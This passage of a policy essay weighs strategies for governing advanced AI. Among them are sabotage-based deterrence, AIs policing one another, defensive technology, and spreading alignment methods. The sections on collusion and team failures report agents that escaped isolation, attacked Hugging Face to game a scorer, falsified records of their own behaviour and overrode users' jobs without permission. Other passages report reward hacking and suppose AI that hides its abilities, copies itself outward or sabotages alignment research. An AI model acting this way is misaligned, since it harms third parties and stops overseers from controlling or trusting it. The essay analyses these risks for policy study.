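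Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threats would be useful against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose a less alarming method than recursion. If it protected its projects and refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". The first two effects would slow the state down, but the last comes close to justifying war, which the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

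### Belief and escalation

Hendrycks and Khoja cite an American policy as proof that ambiguous threats can work, but the same policy also counts against their argument because it could deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China might risk a nuclear response if it sabotaged an American AI project with a cyberattack. Using missiles would be worse, because China seems unable to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear, as Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*.

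Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on ballistic attacks alone. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would go that far, but they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They also warn that if cyberattacks had secretly compromised one side's forces, both sides could go to war expecting to win. Mazarr and the other RAND critics feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

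Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that governments will consider sabotage anyway if they see a rival about to dominate them, so it is better to agree on warnings and limits beforehand. This justifies discussing escalation better than it justifies treating attacks on data centres as legitimate, since governments that come to see such attacks as normal may use them more readily. Abecassis also asks why, as of April 2025, nobody had observed threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. Governments may not yet believe in the danger that MAIM relies on to motivate them.

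Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, treating China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then cause at least six months' delay through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore only about 25%, even though each step is fairly likely. These estimates are one researcher's judgements.

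Whether people should want MAIM to work is a separate matter, which Delaney thinks depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard alignment is, and how much a person minds sharing the future with China. Suppose a slow, joint path has a 70% chance of producing aligned AI and an American race has a 40% chance. If nuclear war counts as a total loss and the two good futures are equally good, MAIM is worth supporting as long as its chance of causing a nuclear war is below 43%. If the race has a 60% chance of producing aligned AI, the limit is 14%. (All of these inputs are invented, and the race's own risk of war would raise both limits.)

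### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is meant to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
| When rivals carry out the threat | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| How visible the trigger is | Governments can usually see missiles coming | Research advances gradually, much of it in secret |
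| What keeps it stable | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that stay open to attack |
| What the response achieves | Near-certain devastation | Uncertain, perhaps only a delay |
| Whether the target must know who attacked | Yes, to retaliate | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |

Hendrycks and Khoja say they meant the nuclear parallel as a teaching aid, and that critics are wrong to test MAIM by the rules of retaliation. MAIM calls for a response before the disaster, so it more closely resembles the American effort to stop Iran from building a bomb. But Iran, like the targets in the MIRI draft's precedents, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

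A formal model helps to explain why the threat has to come early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to AGI with an ordinary nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike costs $I$ to mount and has a probability $\pi$ of disarming the enemy. If it fails, retaliation costs $D$. The strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

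With $I=1$ and $D=100$, victory must be worth more than 12 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of success, and more than 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. Enemy weapons that can survive a strike therefore make peace very stable. In the model's race to AGI, the loser has no such weapons. If the winner's AI is aligned with its owner, it dominates everyone, and if it isn't, the catastrophe hits the loser too. The paper concludes that deterrence fails, which is convincing for threats of revenge. But MAIM relies on stopping the project while its owner is still vulnerable, and the comparison leaves this out.

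Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other. MAIM instead requires each side to be able to disable the other's projects, so protecting data centres would undermine it, even though protecting missiles made the nuclear balance safer.

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would disperse and protect its AI industry, promise not to attack China's, and keep its own AI from falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, without disrupting American progress. A government can't fully follow this advice and also leave its data centres exposed to sabotage. Resilience is the better choice if advantages arrive gradually, but if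 a sudden leap is possible, a rival facing protected data centres could conclude that it must attack before the work is finished.

### From threats to an agreement

Under MAIM, each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, whereas members of the MIRI draft treaty take "protective actions" to enforce limits they have negotiated. MAIM is therefore easier to start but also to misunderstand. It differs from a balance among AI systems, in which existing AIs keep one another in check, because governments threaten one another's projects before anyone has a superintelligence.

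Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threats will lead to an agreement, because a government that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors confirm that its work is harmless. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state cannot threaten to attack forbidden research that it needs inspections to find. It would have to threaten something else, which looks like blackmail. But spies give governments a partial view of their rivals' research, which may be enough to start bargaining. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Outsiders could see violations more easily, but the result would be close to a halt and would lose some of the same benefits.

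The payoffs in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggest that modest threats could sometimes help. In its prisoner's dilemma, a state's payoff is 0.57 if it races while its rival pauses, and 0.50 if both pause. A threat that reduced the expected value of racing alone by an eighth would make a mutual pause stable, because neither state would gain by breaking it. Each state would still want to race if it expected the other to.

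A leader would also have to convince its rival that it would not abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this with a leader whose intentions the rival doesn't know. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If it doesn't, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. If the rival would lose 30 units in a conflict and 100 if exploited, it should attack when it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 30%. Friendly words won't change its estimate, because a ruthless leader would say them too. Delaney suggests a more binding signal, in which the United States would build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strong constraint.

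MAIM needs to give way to a more lasting arrangement, because a standoff that depends on nobody misjudging a rival's research is unlikely to last indefinitely. If it had a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold for some years, until governments can move to a system they can verify. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states might eventually let AI develop better AI, slowly and under joint supervision. That would need much of the trust and inspection that a treaty requires.

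### An AI that nobody meant to build

MAIM offers some protection against accidents. An intelligence recursion could escape its builders' control, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even the builders' allies would have reason to fear it. Rivals can therefore justify sabotage without proving that the builders sought dominance.

The threat of sabotage protects only against projects that look dangerous from outside. The swarm of AI agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident was not part of any state's bid for dominance. Several countries could train misaligned models by ordinary methods, stay level with one another and see no reason for sabotage. A misaligned AI might also hide its abilities until it had copied itself to machines around the world, by which point attacking the original data centre would achieve little.

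Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not seek the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a laboratory is doing and disrupt it without missiles. But weaker security may also make it easier for criminals to steal a model or for a model to escape. A laboratory would somehow have to remain open to foreign intelligence services while keeping out terrorists and containing its own AI.

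## Many AI systems and stronger defences

Under another kind of plan, many developers build advanced AI, and society relies on other AIs, defensive technology and well-prepared institutions to contain any system that becomes dangerous. This plan does not depend on spotting every dangerous AI before it escapes. The world is already closer to this arrangement than to a halt or a single project, though its defences are far from ready.

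### Police, services and shields

In one form of the plan, AIs police one another. Turchin and colleagues call this a "net of AIs" and compare it to the immune system, which stops a cancerous cell from growing without limit. The AIs watch each other constantly, and together they are much more intelligent than any single AI that turns dangerous. They also have different goals, so humanity's future does not depend on getting one AI's goals right. If they settle conflicts by negotiation and trade, they form a "multipolar singleton", which could prevent threats to its control without a single ruler.

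Such a network has limited time to act. Suppose a rogue AI starts with 1% of the network's combined capability and doubles its own capability every month, while the network's doubles every year. The rogue AI catches up in a little over seven months, or in less than seven weeks if it doubles every week. It might not have to catch up, because Turchin and colleagues concede that one AI could kill everybody by a local act, such as making a dangerous virus, before the others could respond.

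*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) proposes policing AIs with a shared record that no single party can alter, like the one behind Bitcoin. The record would hold the AIs' rules and a history of their components. Several AIs would have to agree before anyone could unlock a more capable generation. The record would make it hard to hide cheating afterwards, but it would not help if the voting AIs all shared the same dangerous goal.

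In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposes delivering intelligence as many separate services, an approach he calls Comprehensive AI Services. A translation service, for example, may need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it has translated the text, so it has no use for long-term plans. AI research also consists of bounded tasks, so services could improve AI technology very quickly without any system rewriting itself, while people set objectives and monitored the results from outside.

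Drexler accepts that these services could help somebody build a dangerous agent, but argues that a world already equipped with superintelligent security services could contain it. Turchin and colleagues cite Bostrom's worry about a "second transition", in which a more powerful AI arises inside the system and no longer needs the people. Customers may also prefer agents to services, because an agent that makes money with almost no supervision is very valuable to its owner. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that a single coding agent, Claude Code, would write more than 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026.

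The remaining form, which Vitalik Buterin (2025) calls defensive acceleration in *d/acc*, puts defensive technology first. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up the development of technologies that protect more than they harm and don't hand power to a central authority. Examples include air filters, early detection of diseases in wastewater, and software whose security anyone can check. He argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, because people who are easy to attack must either live in constant danger or accept a protector who may never give up power.

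Superintelligence may arrive before these defences are ready, which Buterin found the most compelling objection to defensive acceleration. One answer is to make people legally liable for harm, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, so that everyone has a reason to secure their machines. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly permit. This resembles the off switch that Barnett and Scher want, so even defensive acceleration may need a temporary halt if time is short.

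Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They would put many defences outside the AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether its user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter can still catch the fraud. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, partly because those developers would become single points of failure. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. Their argument depends on this being roughly right, because a water company that takes ten years to replace its computers is safe only if the threats also grow slowly.

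All three forms share four assumptions, though they do not depend on them equally:

| Assumption | AIs policing one another | Bounded services | Defences first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI gets far ahead of the others | Essential | Essential for security services | Less important for passive defences such as clean air |
| AIs do not collude against people | Essential | Essential where one service checks another | Important where AI runs the defences |
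| AIs differ enough for their errors to cancel | Essential, for aims as well as mistakes | Essential for mistakes | Helpful |
| People can afford the defences | Needed against sudden local attacks | Needed against sudden local attacks | Essential |

### Sharing research

Turchin and colleagues describe an open network of AI teams that exchange ideas, data and results. This sharing would make it hard for any one developer to pull far ahead. Outsiders who kept their work secret would miss many of the network's benefits and be unlikely to overtake it. Secrecy could also draw attention to their work. When German scientists stopped publishing on uranium in 1939, their silence suggested that they were working on a bomb.

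Bostrom made the case against openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If everyone has the same methods, the leaders have a smaller advantage and may be unable to win while using any safety measure that slows them down or reduces performance. Openness can also speed up dangerous research. To Bostrom, sharing safety techniques and being open about goals looked beneficial, but sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities could make the race closer. In the race model that Bostrom built with Armstrong and Shulman, teams could become less careful once they knew how capable their rivals were.

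Releasing a model is also hard to undo. Suppose one person in a million would use it for mass murder. Among 10,000 users, there is a 1% chance of finding such a person, but among 100 million there would be about 100. Wide release also gives the model to far more people who could help defend against attacks, but it makes sense only if they can stop nearly all of them.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

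The clearest evidence on collusion comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and tried to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

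Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate or to attack Hugging Face. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a pass from the automated scorer anyway. The investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, concluded that the agents attacked the company mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had assumed that the scorer would check how they obtained their answers, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so most of this effort was unnecessary.

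Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. Agents also worked on falsifying records of their own behaviour, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small successful falsifications. Amodei described the agents as essentially a "fanatically devoted collective" and wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

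Most of OpenAI's agents took no part in the attack, but this is not very reassuring, because the investigators studied only the agents that used the message board, and many others may never have found it. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. AI police would also have to report the plot to someone outside the group.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, were missing a small fraction of the agents' messages, and did much of the analysis with AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. These limits affect the more detailed percentages more than the main finding, for which they had a very large collection of the messages themselves.

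Drexler argues that collusion among AIs is fragile and that people can easily disrupt it. The agents at OpenAI had unusually good conditions for cooperating, because many had the same goal and came from related models. AIs with different developers and owners might share fewer goals. But OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, which is one of the most obvious safeguards against collusion, and failed. Giving each agent a narrow task with a definite end did not prevent the attack either, because some agents pursued their tasks by means that nobody had permitted. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers thought better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

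### Teams of well-behaved agents

A group of AIs can also fail without plotting anything. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. In one test they had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, the program had to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least

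$$\frac{27\times\$4{,}000 + 73\times\$500}{100} = \$1{,}445.$$

No program could meet both goals, so the test showed which one the agents would sacrifice. Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

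The task in a second test was to produce a news recommender that avoided misinformation but attracted many readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore could not predict how a team would behave from how the same model behaved alone, or even from how a team behaved on another task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues had earlier found that teams behaved less ethically than single models across 12 tasks (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026).

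Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer worked on one part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice the patients it missed or try to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams after the researchers adjusted for differences between models. When they also adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a fix, the gap fell to 4 points. This explanation fitted the news test less well.

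The agents in those teams shared a goal. Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent a different user to serve, which is closer to a world of many AIs with many owners. They ran 77 scenarios in which the users had to share something, and compared the separate agents with a coordinator, a single AI that served everyone. Claude Opus 5 produced these results when the separate agents could communicate:

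| What the users shared | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code to a project | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar, with facts arriving over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, where groups ordered food or booked trips together, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

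Larger groups did worse, and when teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The OpenAI and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but Opus 5 never did. When teams of Claude agents handled group orders and bookings, more than half of their runs included a made-up claim about a person.

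Experiments of this size can show how groups fail and which remedies help, but they are poor at measuring rare disasters. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times in their two main tests. If a combination caused a disaster in 1% of runs, there would be a 74% chance ($0.99^{30}$) of seeing none in 30 runs. Their teams were also much smaller than the group of 1,200 agents on the message board. Paliskara and colleagues used AI judges to identify missing consent and made-up claims, but did not check the judges against people. Neither study can show how superhuman AIs with conflicting aims would treat humanity, but both weaken the assumption that a group will behave well if its members do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws the same general conclusion from real incidents.

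AIs' errors also cancel out only if they differ. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between two services. In two of the models, agents given different random numbers did much better than agents that all received the same number, although they chose each service about equally often overall. AIs trained on similar data may have similar blind spots. If five AI guards each miss 20% of dangerous plans independently, all five will miss about one in 3,000. If they share a blind spot that covers one dangerous plan in ten, they will miss those plans no matter how many guards of the same kind are added.

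Some remedies look promising. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements usually helped the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, while reviews by other agents and group chats did not reliably help. In the clinic, clear instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Teams with a lead used their computing budget better at every team size. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue more generally, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, that groups of AIs need institutions.

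However, these remedies give somebody authority over the whole group, or impose one set of rules on it. A company can do that with its own agents, but doing it for all the AIs in the world would require their owners to agree, or one owner to be powerful enough to force the rest. If a network needs a leader to stay safe, it starts to resemble a single controlling project.

### Cryptography: a head start for defenders

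Whether defences can work depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy a technology makes it to cause harm compared with preventing it. This balance varies by field. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so removing them means switching to cryptography based on different mathematics. The American post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, provide such a replacement.

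The companies told the US government promptly, withheld their methods, and saw no immediate threat to the public. They moved their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. If attackers had a 5% chance each month of making the same discovery, a company that needed seven months to switch would have a 30% chance of being exposed before it finished, compared with 84% for a company that needed three years. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others will too. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

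Defenders have unusual advantages in cryptography. They can copy new software almost for free, and once they have switched, the old attack no longer works on them. AI can also find bad designs before anyone depends on them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. The hard part is replacing cryptography in old equipment that nobody maintains.

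This success does little to support openness or having many equally capable AIs. The defenders had a head start because two companies had strong models that nobody else could use, and they protected it by keeping their methods secret. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes an August letter whose signatories hoped to use a "defenders' window" to make the digital world more secure. If attackers had equally good models from the start, there would be no window. Building defences first may therefore require some developers to stay ahead for a while, which is a problem for a plan that relies on nobody getting far ahead.

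### Biology: the harder case

A biological attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders have to protect billions of people, whose bodies cannot be updated like software. The biologist Kevin Esvelt warned in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people might be able to obtain the information needed to start a pandemic on their own. Designing vaccines faster would save little time. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of that time went on testing and production, which would be harder to speed up with AI than design.

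Delay is dangerous because outbreaks grow exponentially. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows about a millionfold in 100 days, and one that doubles every ten days grows about a thousandfold. Defences already in place when a disease appears are therefore especially valuable. Clean air, for example, would protect people against many airborne diseases, including new ones.

Buterin imagines a virus in 2042 that air filtering has already slowed so much that it dies out once 60% of people take basic precautions. Whether this would work depends on the numbers. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others, that filtering halves this, and that precautions halve it again for the 60% who take them. Each infected person then infects

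$$3 \times 0.5 \times (1 - 0.6\times 0.5) = 1.05$$

others, and the outbreak keeps growing slowly. If filtering prevents 60% of infections instead of half, the result is 0.84 and the outbreak dies out. A modest improvement in ventilation could thus decide the outcome, but somebody has to pay for it in a very large number of buildings before there is an emergency.

The critics are probably right that attack is currently easier than defence in biology. The plan could still work, because society can also make attacks harder to carry out. For example, companies that make DNA can screen their orders, and AI developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests. But these measures restrict access to technology, and they become much less effective if anyone can download a capable model and remove its safeguards.

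### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future even if the defences work and no AI ever seizes power. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's help. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do almost all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions can prosper while giving less weight to what people want.

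People could lose influence without anyone intending it, because a manager who hands decisions to an AI may only be trying to keep up with a competitor. Suppose businesses that let AI decide everything grow by 8% a year, while those that keep people in charge grow by 5%. If each group starts with half the economy, the businesses run by people have about a fifth after 50 years. The faster-growing businesses can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments often have less reason to listen to their citizens.

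One reply is that aligned AIs would warn their owners that they were losing influence and help them prevent it. That would be valuable, but an AI faithful to one company will also help that company compete. Every owner could get excellent advice and they could still lose influence collectively, just as fishermen can all see that a lake is running out of fish and keep fishing.

People can also have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but they own property, vote and receive public support. People who owned shares in an automated economy could live very well. The comparison with pensioners is only partly reassuring, because they live among workers who expect to grow old, and governments still depend on those workers. The reply also doesn't cover people who own no shares.

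Drexler's more direct answer is that competition gives leaders little reason to hand strategic decisions to AIs. A battlefield or a stock market may reward instant reactions, but a government can usually take a few days to consider advice from several AIs. This is plausible where people can judge the advice, but less so where they can't, because a leader may keep the right to decide and still approve whatever the AI recommends. Drexler also warns that competition may favour AIs that give appealing advice over those that give good advice. A law could require people to make certain decisions themselves, but if this slowed a country down, its government would want its rivals to pass the same law.

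## Spreading safe methods to every developer

A world of many AIs is much easier to defend if most of them are safe. One way to achieve this is to find a reliable alignment method and persuade or compel every developer capable of building dangerous AI to use it. This plan doesn't require anyone to stop building AI or any single project to win. Anthropic's annual public benefit report (2026) lists the two halves of the plan as separate goals: solving the technical problems of AI safety, and making safety a universal practice backed by law. Achieving the first goal would be a local solution, and the second describes a mechanism for transferring it to other developers.

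The plan assumes that someone will find a safe method before the world needs it, that developers will be able to tell it works, that its drawbacks will be small enough for them to accept, and that everyone whose adoption matters will adopt it.

Carlsmith describes each developer by a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built, and a "safety range", the most powerful AI it could build safely. The danger arises when any developer's frontier passes its own safety range. Turchin and colleagues think the team with the best safety theory is unlikely to also build the first AGI, so they want safety researchers to put effort into convincing other teams.

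### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that a developer accepts by using a safe method instead of an unsafe one. Carlsmith distinguishes two standards for how low it must be. "Fully competitive safety" means that a careful developer could keep pace with extremely reckless rivals, however capable AI became. "Adequately competitive safety" means that the tax is low enough to avoid a loss of control given the actual competition. The plan requires only the second standard, which governments can help to meet by restraining reckless developers.

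Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a rare account of how much time and staff safety work takes at a leading company. In February 2026 the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model showed signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the assigned task. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the practice tasks on which models learn, for about a month. A separate security effort moved roughly 150 engineers off product work. The company still released its most capable model so far in September, so a leader could bear this burden in 2026. That is weak evidence about the burden of making a superintelligence safe, because nobody yet has a method for doing so whose burden could be estimated.

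A developer that cares only about its own interests adopts a safe method when

$$T < \Delta p \, L + R.$$

Here $T$ is the alignment tax, $\Delta p$ is how much the method reduces the chance of an accident, $L$ is the developer's own loss from an accident, and $R$ is any reward for adopting the method or penalty for refusing it.

Suppose a method cuts each developer's chance of a catastrophic accident from 10% to 1%. The leader is worth $500 billion and would lose all of it in an accident, so the method saves it an expected $45 billion. If the tax is $10 billion, it adopts. A follower worth $40 billion saves only $3.6 billion. If its tax is $8 billion, it doesn't adopt, although an accident might cost the rest of the world trillions. (All of these figures are invented.)

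| Case | Tax after any subsidy | Developer's gain from adopting | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, no policy | $10 billion | $45 billion | Yes |
| Follower, no policy | $8 billion | $3.6 billion | No |
| Follower, $5 billion subsidy | $3 billion | $3.6 billion | Yes |
| Follower, liable for all damage but uninsured | $8 billion | $3.6 billion | No |
| Follower, must insure $100 billion of damage | $8 billion | $12.6 billion | Yes |
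| Follower, licence rule | $8 billion | $13.6 billion | Yes |

Liability alone doesn't change the follower's decision, because the accident would already bankrupt it and a bankrupt company can't pay damages. Compulsory insurance works because a fair insurer would charge $10 billion without the method and $1 billion with it. Under the licence rule, a company caught skipping the method loses $20 billion in profits. Inspectors catch half of the companies that skip it, but catching 22% would be enough to change the follower's decision.

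If neither developer adopts the safe methods, the chance of at least one accident is 19%, assuming the risks are independent. It falls to about 11% if only the leader adopts them and 2% if both do.

Developers apply the rule using their own estimate of the danger. If the follower thinks the method would cut its risk from 1% to 0.1%, it expects to save only $0.36 billion, and the subsidy is no longer enough to make it adopt the method. The insurance requirement and the licence rule still are, because insurers and inspectors don't have to accept the developer's estimate. Carlsmith makes the more hopeful point that almost everyone, including reckless developers, has a reason to avoid losing control of AI, so better information about the danger might change their minds. This helps most with accidents that would also kill the developer, and least with misuse, which mostly harms other people.

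### Alignment research done by AI

Technical approaches to alignment differ in how they could spread. One approach is to improve today's training methods step by step and have AI do much of the research. For example, OpenAI's former superalignment team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it with vast amounts of computing power. Later versions of it would help align each new generation of models. The first company to succeed could publish the results or lend its AI researchers to rivals, though a fix tuned to one company's models might need a lot of adjustment to work on another's.

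This approach has a timing problem, because the same AI can speed up capabilities research. Suppose that at today's pace alignment would take ten years and superintelligence four. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, alignment takes two years and superintelligence less than ten months. To finish in time, alignment research would have to speed up at least two and a half times as much as capabilities research, unless developers slowed capabilities work. Any alignment work that needs long experiments or human judgement would make this harder. A misaligned AI might also do the alignment research badly on purpose.

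As of September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still placed the model well below the company's human researchers. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that an unreleased internal model scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI could substitute for those researchers, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. In a November interview, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training AI from human feedback, discussed the plan to have AIs work out how people can control a superintelligence. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of giving people that control, and the hope is that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. The plan therefore doesn't provide a method that anyone could spread today.

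### Proofs, scientists and services

Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers set out in 2024, would replace testing with mathematical guarantees. It has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will stay within the specification, or puts a limit on the chance that it won't. This approach could spread unusually well because anyone, including a regulator or a rival government, can check a proof without trusting the developer who supplied it. A licence could therefore require such a proof.

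The proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. If it limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something that would cause one, the real risk could be close to 1%. Engineers can describe a power grid well enough for a useful guarantee, but describing everything that a general assistant might do to human society is far harder. AI that is good at mathematics should make proofs easier to produce, though it won't by itself settle what counts as harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work in this area, but in 2026 no leading general-purpose model came with such a proof.

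Bengio's "Scientist AI" would avoid the danger by not being an agent. It would develop theories to explain the available data and would estimate how likely various answers are, without pursuing goals of its own. Other developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm before their agent acts and blocks the action if the chance is too high. They could add the guardrail to an existing agent without retraining it, which should keep the alignment tax low.

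A guardrail protects only the systems it is attached to, and developers in a hurry could leave it off. Somebody could also make a Scientist AI part of an agent by connecting it to software that acts on its answers. Commercial demand for agents, which also threatens Drexler's services, would encourage this. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Scientist AI was still a research programme in 2026, while the leading companies continued to sell agents.

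Turchin and colleagues proposed selling AI safety as a service, which they expect to reach more developers than "just publishing a PDF with explanations". A specialist company would adapt an alignment method to each customer's AI, train the customer's staff and provide support. Customers would have a selfish reason to pay, since a reliable method would protect them from their own AI and let them choose its goals.

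This market has a weakness because customers can't easily judge what they are buying. If a thorough method costs $8 billion and a superficial one costs $1 billion, and a model looks equally well behaved after either, most customers will buy the cheaper one. In 2026 companies could buy outside testing and monitoring, but nobody could sell them a proven method for aligning superintelligence. Some practices spread by other means. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to rules on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI shared details of the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic used them to design tests for its own models. Neither exchange needed a treaty, but both involved companies that already wanted to cooperate.

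### How hard alignment is

Experts disagree enormously about whether current human institutions could align superintelligence. In an August 2026 debate transcribed by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suspected that these institutions could not. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, strongly disagreed.

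The evidence from ordinary use is fairly encouraging. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible, and did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own. METR (2026) agreed with the rating after an outside review but found several supporting claims weak. It was more confident in the rating because the model had already spent weeks in public use without a major incident.

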